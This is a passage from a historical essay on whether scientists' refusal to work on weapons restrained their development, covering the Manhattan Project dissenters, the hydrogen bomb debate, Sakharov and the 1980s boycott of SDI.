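Isidor Rabi turned down Oppenheimer's offer to be associate director at Los Alamos, though he visited as an adviser. He stayed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he was helping to develop radar. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, thinks his main reason was that he wanted to defeat Germany. Rabi believed that the Allies could lose the war without enough radar, whereas the bomb was a long shot. His wife also did not want to move. He had a moral objection too. He had hated bombing since he saw pictures of a Japanese raid on Shanghai, and said that a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". However, he admitted that he minded less when the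 victims were Germans, and his radar helped bombers find German cities. He later accepted the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way to end the war quickly.

These refusals do not seem to have delayed the bomb. Watkins correctly argues that nobody could have built it if every scientist had refused, but he adds that the overwhelming majority agreed to take part. We cannot tell whether the ablest physicists refused more often than others, because no list exists of everyone the recruiters approached. Most of the known refusers could continue their careers elsewhere. By contrast, Helen Smith, who had studied under Born and was just graduating, gave up physics for law after Hiroshima. She may have sacrificed more than some of the famous refusers did.

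### Rotblat's exit

Joseph Rotblat's reason for joining the project depended on the threat of a German bomb. Early in 1939, as a physicist in Poland, he realised that a chain reaction in uranium could cause a huge explosion, and he tried to forget the idea. After Germany invaded Poland, he decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, as he recalls in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. He began experiments in Liverpool and moved to Los Alamos at the start of 1944.

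At Los Alamos, Rotblat saw how much effort the bomb required, even from a country with its resources intact, and began to doubt that Germany could make one. He stayed because the Germans might have found a short cut. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who often came to Rotblat's room to listen to the BBC news, told him he feared a nuclear arms race after the war. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

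*Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from Rotblat's 1985 essay, describes what happened next. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove the conversations it described, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and a box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the way.

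Most of this story comes from Rotblat himself, who told it decades later, and the cover story may have been partly true. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he had at first refused to become a British citizen because he intended to return to Poland and rebuild science there. Still, his later life supports his account, since he moved into medical physics and spent the next half-century campaigning against nuclear weapons.

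Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, calls Rotblat the only scientist who left on moral grounds. Lamperti agrees, as does Holdren in *Retrospective*, an obituary for the journal Science. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned within weeks in 1943, but mainly because of the army's secrecy rules. It would be safer to call Rotblat the only known case, because another scientist could have left with a similar cover story and never corrected it. Robert Wilson, who ran the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, had no idea at the time that anyone had left on moral grounds. Even if there were several hidden cases, they would be a small fraction of the hundreds of scientists there.

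Rotblat gave several reasons why other scientists stayed on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

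He could not discuss the question with colleagues after he asked to leave, so his estimate of the majority is only an impression. But other scientists' words support what he said about curiosity. The Hungarian physicist Edward Teller wrote to Szilard in July 1945 that he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me", and that duty alone could never have made him do it (*Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*). Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined, according to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002).

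Wilson's case is harder to explain by indifference. He had a Quaker background and organised a meeting at Los Alamos on "The impact of the gadget on civilization". Oppenheimer came and argued that the world had to see the bomb to learn how to control it, and Wilson let himself be persuaded. He later said he could not understand why he had not stopped work when Germany surrendered, but that the idea was "not in the air".

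### The race argument without Germany

The end of the German threat was an unusually good test of premise 3, that people without malice who see the danger will hold back. Many scientists had joined mainly because of that threat, and their skills and character stayed the same after it vanished. If only the race argument had kept them at work, many should have left in the winter of 1944, or at the latest when Germany surrendered in May 1945. But Wilson recalled that nobody "slowed up a bit".

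The project's leaders had never relied on the German threat to the same extent. Byers quotes the minutes of a committee that was already discussing in May 1943 whether to drop the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. In March 1945 Groves told the undersecretary of war that abandoning the bomb would make a "complete mess" of things, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture", but that the project would still need to go ahead.

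Some scientists were slow to realise that the Allies would use the bomb even if Germany did not have one. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit led the scientific side of the Allied mission that searched Europe for a German bomb. Lamperti describes how Goudsmit told an officer on Groves's staff that, since the Germans had no bomb, the Allies would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Allies had such a weapon, they would use it.

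For most of the staff, other reasons for building the bomb replaced the fear of a German one. Rotblat said that people gradually stopped thinking of the bomb as a deterrent and began to think of it as a way to end the war with Japan, and that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners encouraged this change. Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, so this was no longer an argument about a race. It closely resembled Haber's claim that gas would save lives by shortening the war. The idea of a race survived in another form, since Groves and some politicians were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

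### Farm Hall

German physicists' failure to build a bomb raised the possibility that they had held back on purpose. In 1945 the Allies detained ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. The group included Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German nuclear project, and Otto Hahn, who had felt ashamed of his work on poison gas but continued it.

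On the evening of 6 August, the German scientists heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, suggested that Germany had not made one because its physicists had not wanted to, on principle. Hahn said he did not believe this, though he was thankful that they had failed. Heisenberg gave a more practical explanation. He said they would not have had the courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

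Historians have argued about these remarks ever since the British government released the transcripts in 1992. The journalist Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg understood how to make a bomb and quietly steered officials away from it. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose thinks Heisenberg would have served the regime but got the physics wrong. The transcripts give Rose some support. Heisenberg at first doubted the news, and told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of the rare isotope uranium-235, which is many times too much. He had little reason to pretend to Hahn. But about a week later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a far better estimate, and his defenders think he could not have corrected himself so quickly unless he had already understood the problem.

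Weiss, in *Scientific blinders*, finds little sign of restraint among the German physicists. They concentrated on building a reactor, but they knew it could produce plutonium for a bomb. Walther Gerlach, one of the project's leaders, had assured Nazi officials that a politician who possessed such an engine could achieve anything he wanted. The physicists worked even harder as Germany's defeat approached. When Gerlach asked at Farm Hall what they had been working for, Hahn listed technical aims, such as building an engine and producing elements. Weiss thinks their confused conversations that evening suggest they had never seriously discussed the project's ethics.

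Weizsäcker's explanation was also convenient for a scientist whose side had just lost the war and the race for the bomb. Germany's leaders had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full industrial programme, so the physicists never had to choose between building a bomb for Hitler and openly refusing. If Heisenberg secretly held back, he left no clear evidence. The physicist Max von Laue, also at Farm Hall, is a better example of restraint because he stayed out of the uranium work.

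### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

In the spring of 1945 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, allowed James Franck to set up a committee on the political and social consequences of the bomb. Franck had helped Haber with poison gas 30 years earlier. The committee's seven members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, a young chemist who had helped discover plutonium. They finished their report on 11 June, while the government was deciding how to use the first bombs.

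*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that the United States should not hurry to bomb Japan, whether or not an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. If not, an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned of the bomb, and the United States would do better to delay the race while it built up its lead.

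Franck and colleagues also compared the bomb with poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas, but polls showed that Americans would oppose using it even to speed up victory over Japan. Franck and colleagues thought the public might also oppose an atomic attack on civilians if people understood what it would do.

The Franck Report opposed using the bomb less absolutely than its reputation suggests. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Franck and his colleagues would have accepted an attack on Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. Kirstein calls their arguments tactical, not ethical. But the report did describe the bomb as an indiscriminate way to destroy civilian life, and Franck and his colleagues may have emphasized national security because they thought it would be more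 likely to persuade a war minister.

Compton sent the report to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, with a covering note that undermined it. He warned that delay would prolong the war and lead to more deaths, and said that a panel of scientists would soon give its own view. Compton was on the panel, along with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley.

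The panel's answer, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, is dated 16 June. The four men reported that their colleagues were divided and that some wanted a purely technical demonstration. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand. On 21 June the government's Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, agreed that the United States should use the bomb without warning, according to OSTI, the US energy department's office of scientific information.

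Compton and colleagues wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Franck and colleagues had made a similar disclaimer, but thought they were obliged to give advice because they knew of a danger the public did not. The panel's disclaimer helped Oppenheimer keep other scientists out of politics, although its own members were involved in politics themselves, having just advised on the most important military question of the year.

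### Szilard's petition

Szilard tried to reach the president directly with a petition, which he wrote on 3 July 1945 and sent to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he admitted that the petition might have little effect, but he wanted scientists to put their moral opposition on record. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, although Germans who protested had risked their lives and scientists on the project risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

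Teller received a copy of the petition at Los Alamos and did not circulate it. He wrote back that no amount of protest would "save our souls", and that having built the bomb by accident of history gave scientists no right to a say in its use. He thought that using it in combat might even help convince people that another war would be fatal. In a later interview, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics, and that he was ashamed of having given in. Thomsen notes in *Physics and Military Research* that Teller also wrote in his memoirs that this argument was weak because Oppenheimer took part in the decision himself.

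The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test, and has 70 signatures. The signers asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. They did not ask for a demonstration of the bomb.

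Compton and others claimed that Szilard first demanded a complete ban on using the bomb, then softened this demand to get more signatures. The Nuclear Museum gives a similar account. Kirstein compared the two versions of the petition and found that both allowed the United States to use the bomb if Japan rejected its terms, although the first used much harsher language. His reading seems better because it relies on the text of the petitions rather than on what Szilard's opponents said about them.

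At Oak Ridge, 18 scientists signed an amended version of Szilard's petition that called for an explicit warning about the new weapon. Two others, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition in which they accused Szilard of endangering security and spoke for people with children "in the foxholes". Parker also told Compton that an impressive weapon would help tame the Soviet Union. Kirstein counts 87 names on the various Oak Ridge petitions, but the army stopped Szilard's original from circulating there, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people agreed with him.

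Truman never saw any of the petitions. Szilard gave his to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy. Groves kept it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Stimson's office then filed it away.

Signing Szilard's petition was riskier than he had suggested. After the war, officials compiled lists that classed the signers as "important" or "not important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, but according to the Nuclear Museum, few signers continued in weapons work, because many could not get a security clearance and others objected to it. Szilard's fame gave him some protection that a junior chemist did not have.

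### The Chicago poll

Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled while the petition was circulating. Farrington Daniels, a chemist who helped run the laboratory, had section chiefs show their staff five options, and each person put the number of the option closest to their own view in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he had set out to poll.

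| How to use the weapon against Japan | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In whatever way would be militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender with the fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "A military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. An experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
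| 4. No military use, but a public demonstration | 16 | 11% |
| 5. No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

Gizmodo notes that people have used these figures to support opposite conclusions. The first three options, which together received 87 per cent of the vote, all allow military use. But 85 per cent of the voters did not choose the first option, which was the closest to what the government was planning.

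How to interpret the result depends mostly on what the 69 people who chose the second option meant. Kirstein explains that "military demonstration" could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that people also used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. Only 15 per cent of those polled supported anything like the attack on Hiroshima if the 69 meant a limited attack, but up to 61 per cent did if they meant bombing a city, although the 69 still wanted to give Japan a chance to surrender before any further attacks. Only 19 of the 150 wanted no military use.

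The voters also risked nothing because the vote was anonymous, so it measured their opinions rather than their restraint. The petition was a better test of restraint because signers had to give their names.

### Chicago and Los Alamos

Most of the organised dissent came from Chicago, not Los Alamos. Ability is unlikely to explain the difference, since both laboratories employed some of the best physicists in the world. Byers points to the pace of work. The Chicago scientists had largely solved their main problems by 1944 and began to discuss what nuclear energy would mean after the war, while people at Los Alamos were rushing to finish the bombs.

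Dissent was also easier in Chicago. The scientists there had already done most of their part, so they could ask the government to wait without abandoning a problem they were close to solving. If the staff at Los Alamos had held back, they would have given up the test just before learning whether the bomb worked. Rotblat's colleagues who had moral concerns most often told him that they stayed because they wanted to find out.

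The comparison is not entirely fair to Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer stopped the petition from reaching most of the staff. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about it and thought it was a good idea, though she believed the military had already made up its mind. Some of her colleagues would probably have signed. The army tried to limit discussion in Chicago as well by ordering the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway. Secrecy also kept many project workers from knowing they were making a bomb, so they had no chance to object.

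### Where the most eminent stood

Twenty of the petition's 70 signers, or about 29 per cent, were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants. Junior staff signed at a higher rate than senior staff only if they made up less than that share of the people who had the chance to sign. Job titles are also an unreliable guide to mastery here. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, is listed as a physicist, while the lesser-known Leo Ohlinger is listed as a senior engineer.

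The most eminent scientists were divided. Compton, Lawrence and Fermi already had Nobel Prizes when they recommended military use, and Oppenheimer was probably the most influential scientist in the project. Among the objectors, Franck already had a Nobel Prize. Seaborg, who signed Franck's report, and Wigner and the chemist Robert Mulliken, who signed the petition, won theirs later. The four panel members had more responsibility for delivering the bomb than most of the objectors and were closer to the officials who wanted to use it, which may explain their position better than their ability does.

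Eminent scientists could also object in private. In 1944 Bohr met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, to try to prevent an arms race. Churchill was so angry that he suggested confining Bohr. Einstein then proposed that he and Bohr inform leading scientists in other countries, but Bohr insisted on keeping to the wartime secrecy rules. Szilard got a meeting with James Byrnes, the future secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable. A young research assistant could not have arranged such meetings, but these private efforts failed, as the petition did.

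### After Hiroshima

Some of the objectors' predictions came true. Franck and colleagues had estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The estimate was partly lucky, since they could not have known that Fuchs was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 but, according to von Hippel, gave it top priority only after Hiroshima. As at Ypres, using the weapon intensified the race that its builders feared.

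Dissent had more effect once the bomb was no longer secret. In the autumn of 1945 Congress considered a bill that younger scientists feared would place even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass it quickly. Within a month, groups from the project's laboratories had opened a volunteer-run office in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Politicians and journalists were eager to meet them. By the end of the year the bill had stalled, and Congress later chose a rival plan that put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

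The younger scientists had defeated a bill that three of the four panel members supported, but they were asking for civilian control of nuclear research, not an end to nuclear weapons. Their influence faded quickly as the public lost interest and most of them went back to research and teaching.

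## Collective objection from the hydrogen bomb to missile defence

Premise 4 is that enough experts holding back will stop dangerous work or change it. The hydrogen bomb was a favourable test of this idea, because in 1949 the American government's senior scientific advisers opposed the weapon before anyone knew how to build it.

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse. Its designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding more cheap fuel. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and some American physicists and politicians responded by demanding a crash programme for the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do.

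### The 1949 report

Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chair. The others were Fermi, Rabi, the physicist Lee DuBridge, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, two men from industry, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley, and James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon, although its members thought the effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

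They disagreed about how firmly to renounce it. Six of them, all but Fermi and Rabi, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought that using it would mean deciding to slaughter vast numbers of civilians, and that it might become a weapon of genocide. They also thought that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They expected existing instruments to detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

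None of the eight rejected nuclear weapons. The same report recommended more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and recommended that the commission study how to produce more material for bombs.

DuBridge later quantified part of the military case in a letter, from which Galison and Bernstein (1989) reconstruct his reasoning in *In Any Light*. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy 100 times the area. Against real targets, about 30 atomic bombs would do the same damage as one Super. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed.

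The committee's unanimity was partly the work of Conant, who objected on moral grounds from the start. Several people who were there or close to the debate credited him with leading the opposition. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon, and Fermi and Rabi began the weekend leaning towards going ahead. Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had written that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

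### The case for the Super

Edward Teller had denied premise 4 outright in a 1945 letter to Fermi. If the hydrogen bomb was possible, he wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and scientists could only delay it by some years. He supported building it more consistently than anyone else in the debate. In 1949 he campaigned for it alongside Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez of Berkeley, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the chemist Harold Urey supported them. These men were about as distinguished as the objectors, so ability does not explain who took which side.

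Lawrence and Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead and that, for the first time, they feared America could lose a war. McMahon then attacked the committee's moral argument by asking how one Super that burned 1,000 square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that burned the same area. The question was awkward for the committee's members, who had just recommended more atomic weapons. DuBridge replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, the country should try to improve it.

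The commissioners voted three to two against the weapon, but two of the three soon wavered. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, President Truman approved the programme in a seven-minute meeting. In a poll around that time, 73 per cent of Americans were in favour, though about half preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

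Truman had forbidden his scientific advisers to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public, so the people who knew most about it could not try to persuade voters. Several objectors blamed this secrecy for their defeat. Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists on either side decided the outcome, because Truman and Acheson were already inclined to build the bomb.

### From refusal to "technically sweet"

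For a few months after Truman's decision, the programme had trouble finding physicists. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, told the laboratory's director that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", but that a war might change his mind. Richard Feynman turned the work down too, though Galison and Bernstein quote no moral reason from him. The director complained that men like Oppenheimer and Bethe were discouraging others by their lack of enthusiasm. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined the project, called the shortage of people to work on new designs "terrifying". He set up a branch at Princeton because the theorists would not come to Los Alamos.

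Bethe's refusal did not last long. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, he and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to consult, and Bethe hoped they would find that the bomb could not work. For a while this seemed likely. Fermi went to Los Alamos to work with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, and their calculations indicated that the fusion reaction in the existing design would die out.

Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way round the problem. Earlier designs had used the atomic bomb to heat the hydrogen fuel. In the new one, X-rays from the atomic bomb compressed the fuel to a very high density, which made fusion far easier to sustain. By Teller's account, Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the idea when experts met to discuss it that June. Bethe joined the effort, and Fermi and Rabi also worked on the weapon at least part-time. The United States tested a device the size of a house in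 the autumn of 1952. In March 1954 it tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry, which was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Oppenheimer explained the change in 1954, at a hearing on whether he was a security risk. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He added that the atomic bomb had been the same. This fits the curiosity Rotblat had noticed among his colleagues at Los Alamos.

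But Oppenheimer had a motive for describing his change of mind this way. His accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, and a purely technical reason for his earlier doubts made him look less like an opponent of government policy. He also testified that the committee's opposition had never been permanent. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the lawyer questioning him then made him confirm that he had signed the sentence saying a super bomb should never be produced.

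Bethe gave a different reason. He thought that if Americans could build the bomb, the Soviet Union could too, so the United States had to get it first. The breakthrough made the work more tempting and the Soviet threat more believable at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The advisers had condemned the Super for the number of civilians it would kill, and the new design did not answer that moral objection because it would kill just as many.

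The objectors may have delayed the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that the United States could have had it about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the work his moral support in 1945. If he was right, the scientists' reluctance delayed the bomb by several years, but governments did not use that time to reach an agreement. Bethe replied that the crucial idea was an unpredictable inspiration, and that more staff would not have produced it sooner. On Bethe's account, the bomb depended on two men who were both willing to work on it, and everyone else's reluctance made little difference.

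The objectors eventually suffered for their dissent. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant or DuBridge when their terms ended in 1952, and in 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance. Many physicists, in turn, shunned Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer.

### Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov was the nearest Soviet counterpart to both Teller and Oppenheimer. He joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948, aged 27, and soon proposed a design with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953. He then helped develop a design like Teller and Ulam's, which was tested successfully in November 1955. He acted without malice and accepted the race argument. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he recalled believing that the work was essential because it would balance American power.

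Sakharov's doubts grew after he had made his main contributions. At a banquet following the 1955 test, he proposed a toast to bombs that would explode only over test sites and never over cities. The officer who had directed the test answered with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave others to aim them. In the late 1950s he calculated that fallout from each megaton of atmospheric tests would eventually kill thousands of people, and he began pressing for an end to them.

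In 1961 Sakharov sent the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a note opposing a new series of tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other officials and told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work on a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October. The following year he tried again to stop a test, which he considered a needless duplicate because two rival laboratories had built very similar bombs, and again he failed. Like Bethe, he kept contributing to a weapons programme after objecting to it.

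Sakharov's heaviest penalties came after he turned to wider political dissent. In 1968 he wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. After it appeared abroad, the authorities barred him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, but the government would not let him travel to collect it. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government took away his state honours and exiled him to the closed city of Gorky, where doctors force-fed him during hunger strikes. He returned to Moscow in December 1986.

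Sakharov's experience also bears on whether the American advisers could have prevented a race. The Soviet Union did not test a full hydrogen bomb until 20 months after the big American test of March 1954. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, later argued from this gap that the United States had been far enough ahead to risk holding back, and may have missed a chance to stop the race. Sakharov disagreed, writing in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. Sakharov had inside knowledge of the Soviet programme but not of Stalin's decisions, and Stalin died in 1953, before either test.

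### From service to opposition

The historian Sarah Bridger follows leading American scientists through the next three decades in her 2015 book *Scientists at War*. In the 1950s and early 1960s, most felt honoured to advise the government and kept doing so when it rejected their advice. They believed they could do more good from within, and many wanted the United States to keep its lead in weapons, especially after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957.

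The Vietnam War weakened that belief. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb and advised Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, resigned as an adviser after failing to influence policy on the war. *An Ethical Evolution* (American Scientist, 2015) recounts that he insisted he had not become a "peacenik", but that his resignation surprised colleagues who thought their duty was to advise in private. Younger scientists picketed laboratories and demanded that universities end their military ties. JASON, an elite group that advised the Pentagon, could no longer attract the best young researchers.

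Scientists' withdrawal from defence work had more effect on who did the work than on what was done. Bridger writes that government posts came to attract "loyal talent eager to work within the defense establishment". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and some other universities cut their official ties with military laboratories, but informal connections survived.

Robert Krinsky, a disarmament campaigner writing in Science for the People's *Science and the Military* in 1988, calculated that Pentagon research money for universities fell by 22 per cent from 1969 to 1970 and was 48 per cent below its 1969 level by 1975. He attributed the cuts to campus protests. Congress had also restricted military research in 1970, and the Vietnam War was winding down, so it is hard to say how much the protests contributed. Funding later rose again, reaching more than double its 1977 level by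 1986.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. In the spring of 1985 its science office began recruiting academics and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois responded with a petition whose signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

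By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to the organisers' figures in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the previous autumn. According to a September 1986 magazine report reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, 57 per cent of professors in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. No earlier refusal described here involved nearly as many leading scientists.

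The signers had technical as well as moral objections to SDI, and many thought it could not work. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, told Physics Today that physicists found the idea of a foolproof missile shield more insulting to their scientific judgement than to their moral sensibilities. Bridger adds that SDI threatened the idea of deterrence, which older scientists had long used to justify their weapons work, and that this united them with the Vietnam generation.

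A telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society supports that reading. Respondents thought SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, and those who said they knew most about it were the most opposed. Yet more respondents approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. They also favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 to 21 per cent. Many physicists who disliked the programme therefore probably had no objection to colleagues taking its money for research.

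Signing required more sacrifice from some scientists than from others. Some signers expected to suffer for it. One assistant professor of physics, quoted in *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, said that military work was "where the money is these days". But many others probably worked in fields that SDI would never have funded. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had less choice about their funding, and for some a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. They circulated a separate letter that asked Congress to limit the programme but did not promise to refuse the work.

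Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that helped inspire SDI, did resign from Livermore. The Scientist's *So They Say* describes how he sold his house, told the laboratory he had flu and went into hiding.

Engineers were more willing to take part than physicists. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell, one of the two universities where the pledge began, estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had some interest in SDI contracts. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used the money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals and saw the programme as having little to do with shooting down missiles. Others defended the right to accept SDI money. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to refuse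 its funds.

The programme still found university researchers despite the boycott. According to Krinsky, SDI funding for universities, in 1982 dollars, rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, as thousands of academics were signing, and then fell to $101.3 million in 1987. The boycott may have contributed to the fall, but the 1987 total was still four times the 1985 figure. An SDI official pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research, which was the kind of work academic physicists were best placed to withhold.

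The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* observes that scientists could have refused SDI money in silence, and that a key purpose of the petition was to reach Congress and the public. Besides withholding their labour, the signers wanted to deny the programme the prestige of famous universities. They probably helped make it look less credible, but the public was slow to agree. In January 1985, 62 per cent of Americans thought a Star Wars system could work, and 58 per cent still did that November.

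The United States never built Reagan's shield and ended SDI in 1993. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the technology had fallen far short of what its backers had promised. Those two developments would probably have ended the programme even without a boycott.

### Willing substitutes and public pressure

Leading scientists thus opposed the government more openly in the 1980s than in the 1950s, but had less influence. According to Hymans's (2016) review, *Scientists at War*, Bridger's explanation is that defence research had spread from elite universities and national laboratories to new companies and less prestigious universities, so officials no longer needed the people who objected most. The engineers who took SDI money fit this account.

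Hymans doubts Bridger's explanation because she studied the papers of elite scientists, and so cannot show that researchers at less prestigious universities had fewer scruples. He suggests other causes, including the loss of faculty control over universities and the growing political strength of evangelical Christians, who were less inclined to defer to scientists. Bridger's explanation also fits the hydrogen bomb poorly, because in 1950 a small elite had most of the relevant skill and the government still overruled its own advisers. The shortage of theorists gave the objectors some bargaining power, but to succeed they would have had to keep refusing through the Korean War, and Teller and Ulam would have had to join them.

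In Bridger's examples of success, the scientists shared the government's broad aims and pressed it for specific changes. She credits Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, with a crucial part in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. DuBridge, who had signed the 1949 report, later became President Nixon's science adviser and helped persuade him to support ratifying the Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons.

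Wiesner also had public opinion on his side on the test ban. The large American test of March 1954 had exposed a Japanese fishing crew to fallout and killed one of them, and the protests that followed led Eisenhower to consider a moratorium. In Moscow, Sakharov had urged his minister to take up the idea of a ban that exempted underground explosions. The exemption made the ban easier for both governments to accept. Neither had to give up a weapon under the treaty, and both went on testing new ones underground.

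## Biological weapons: secrecy and the closed laboratory

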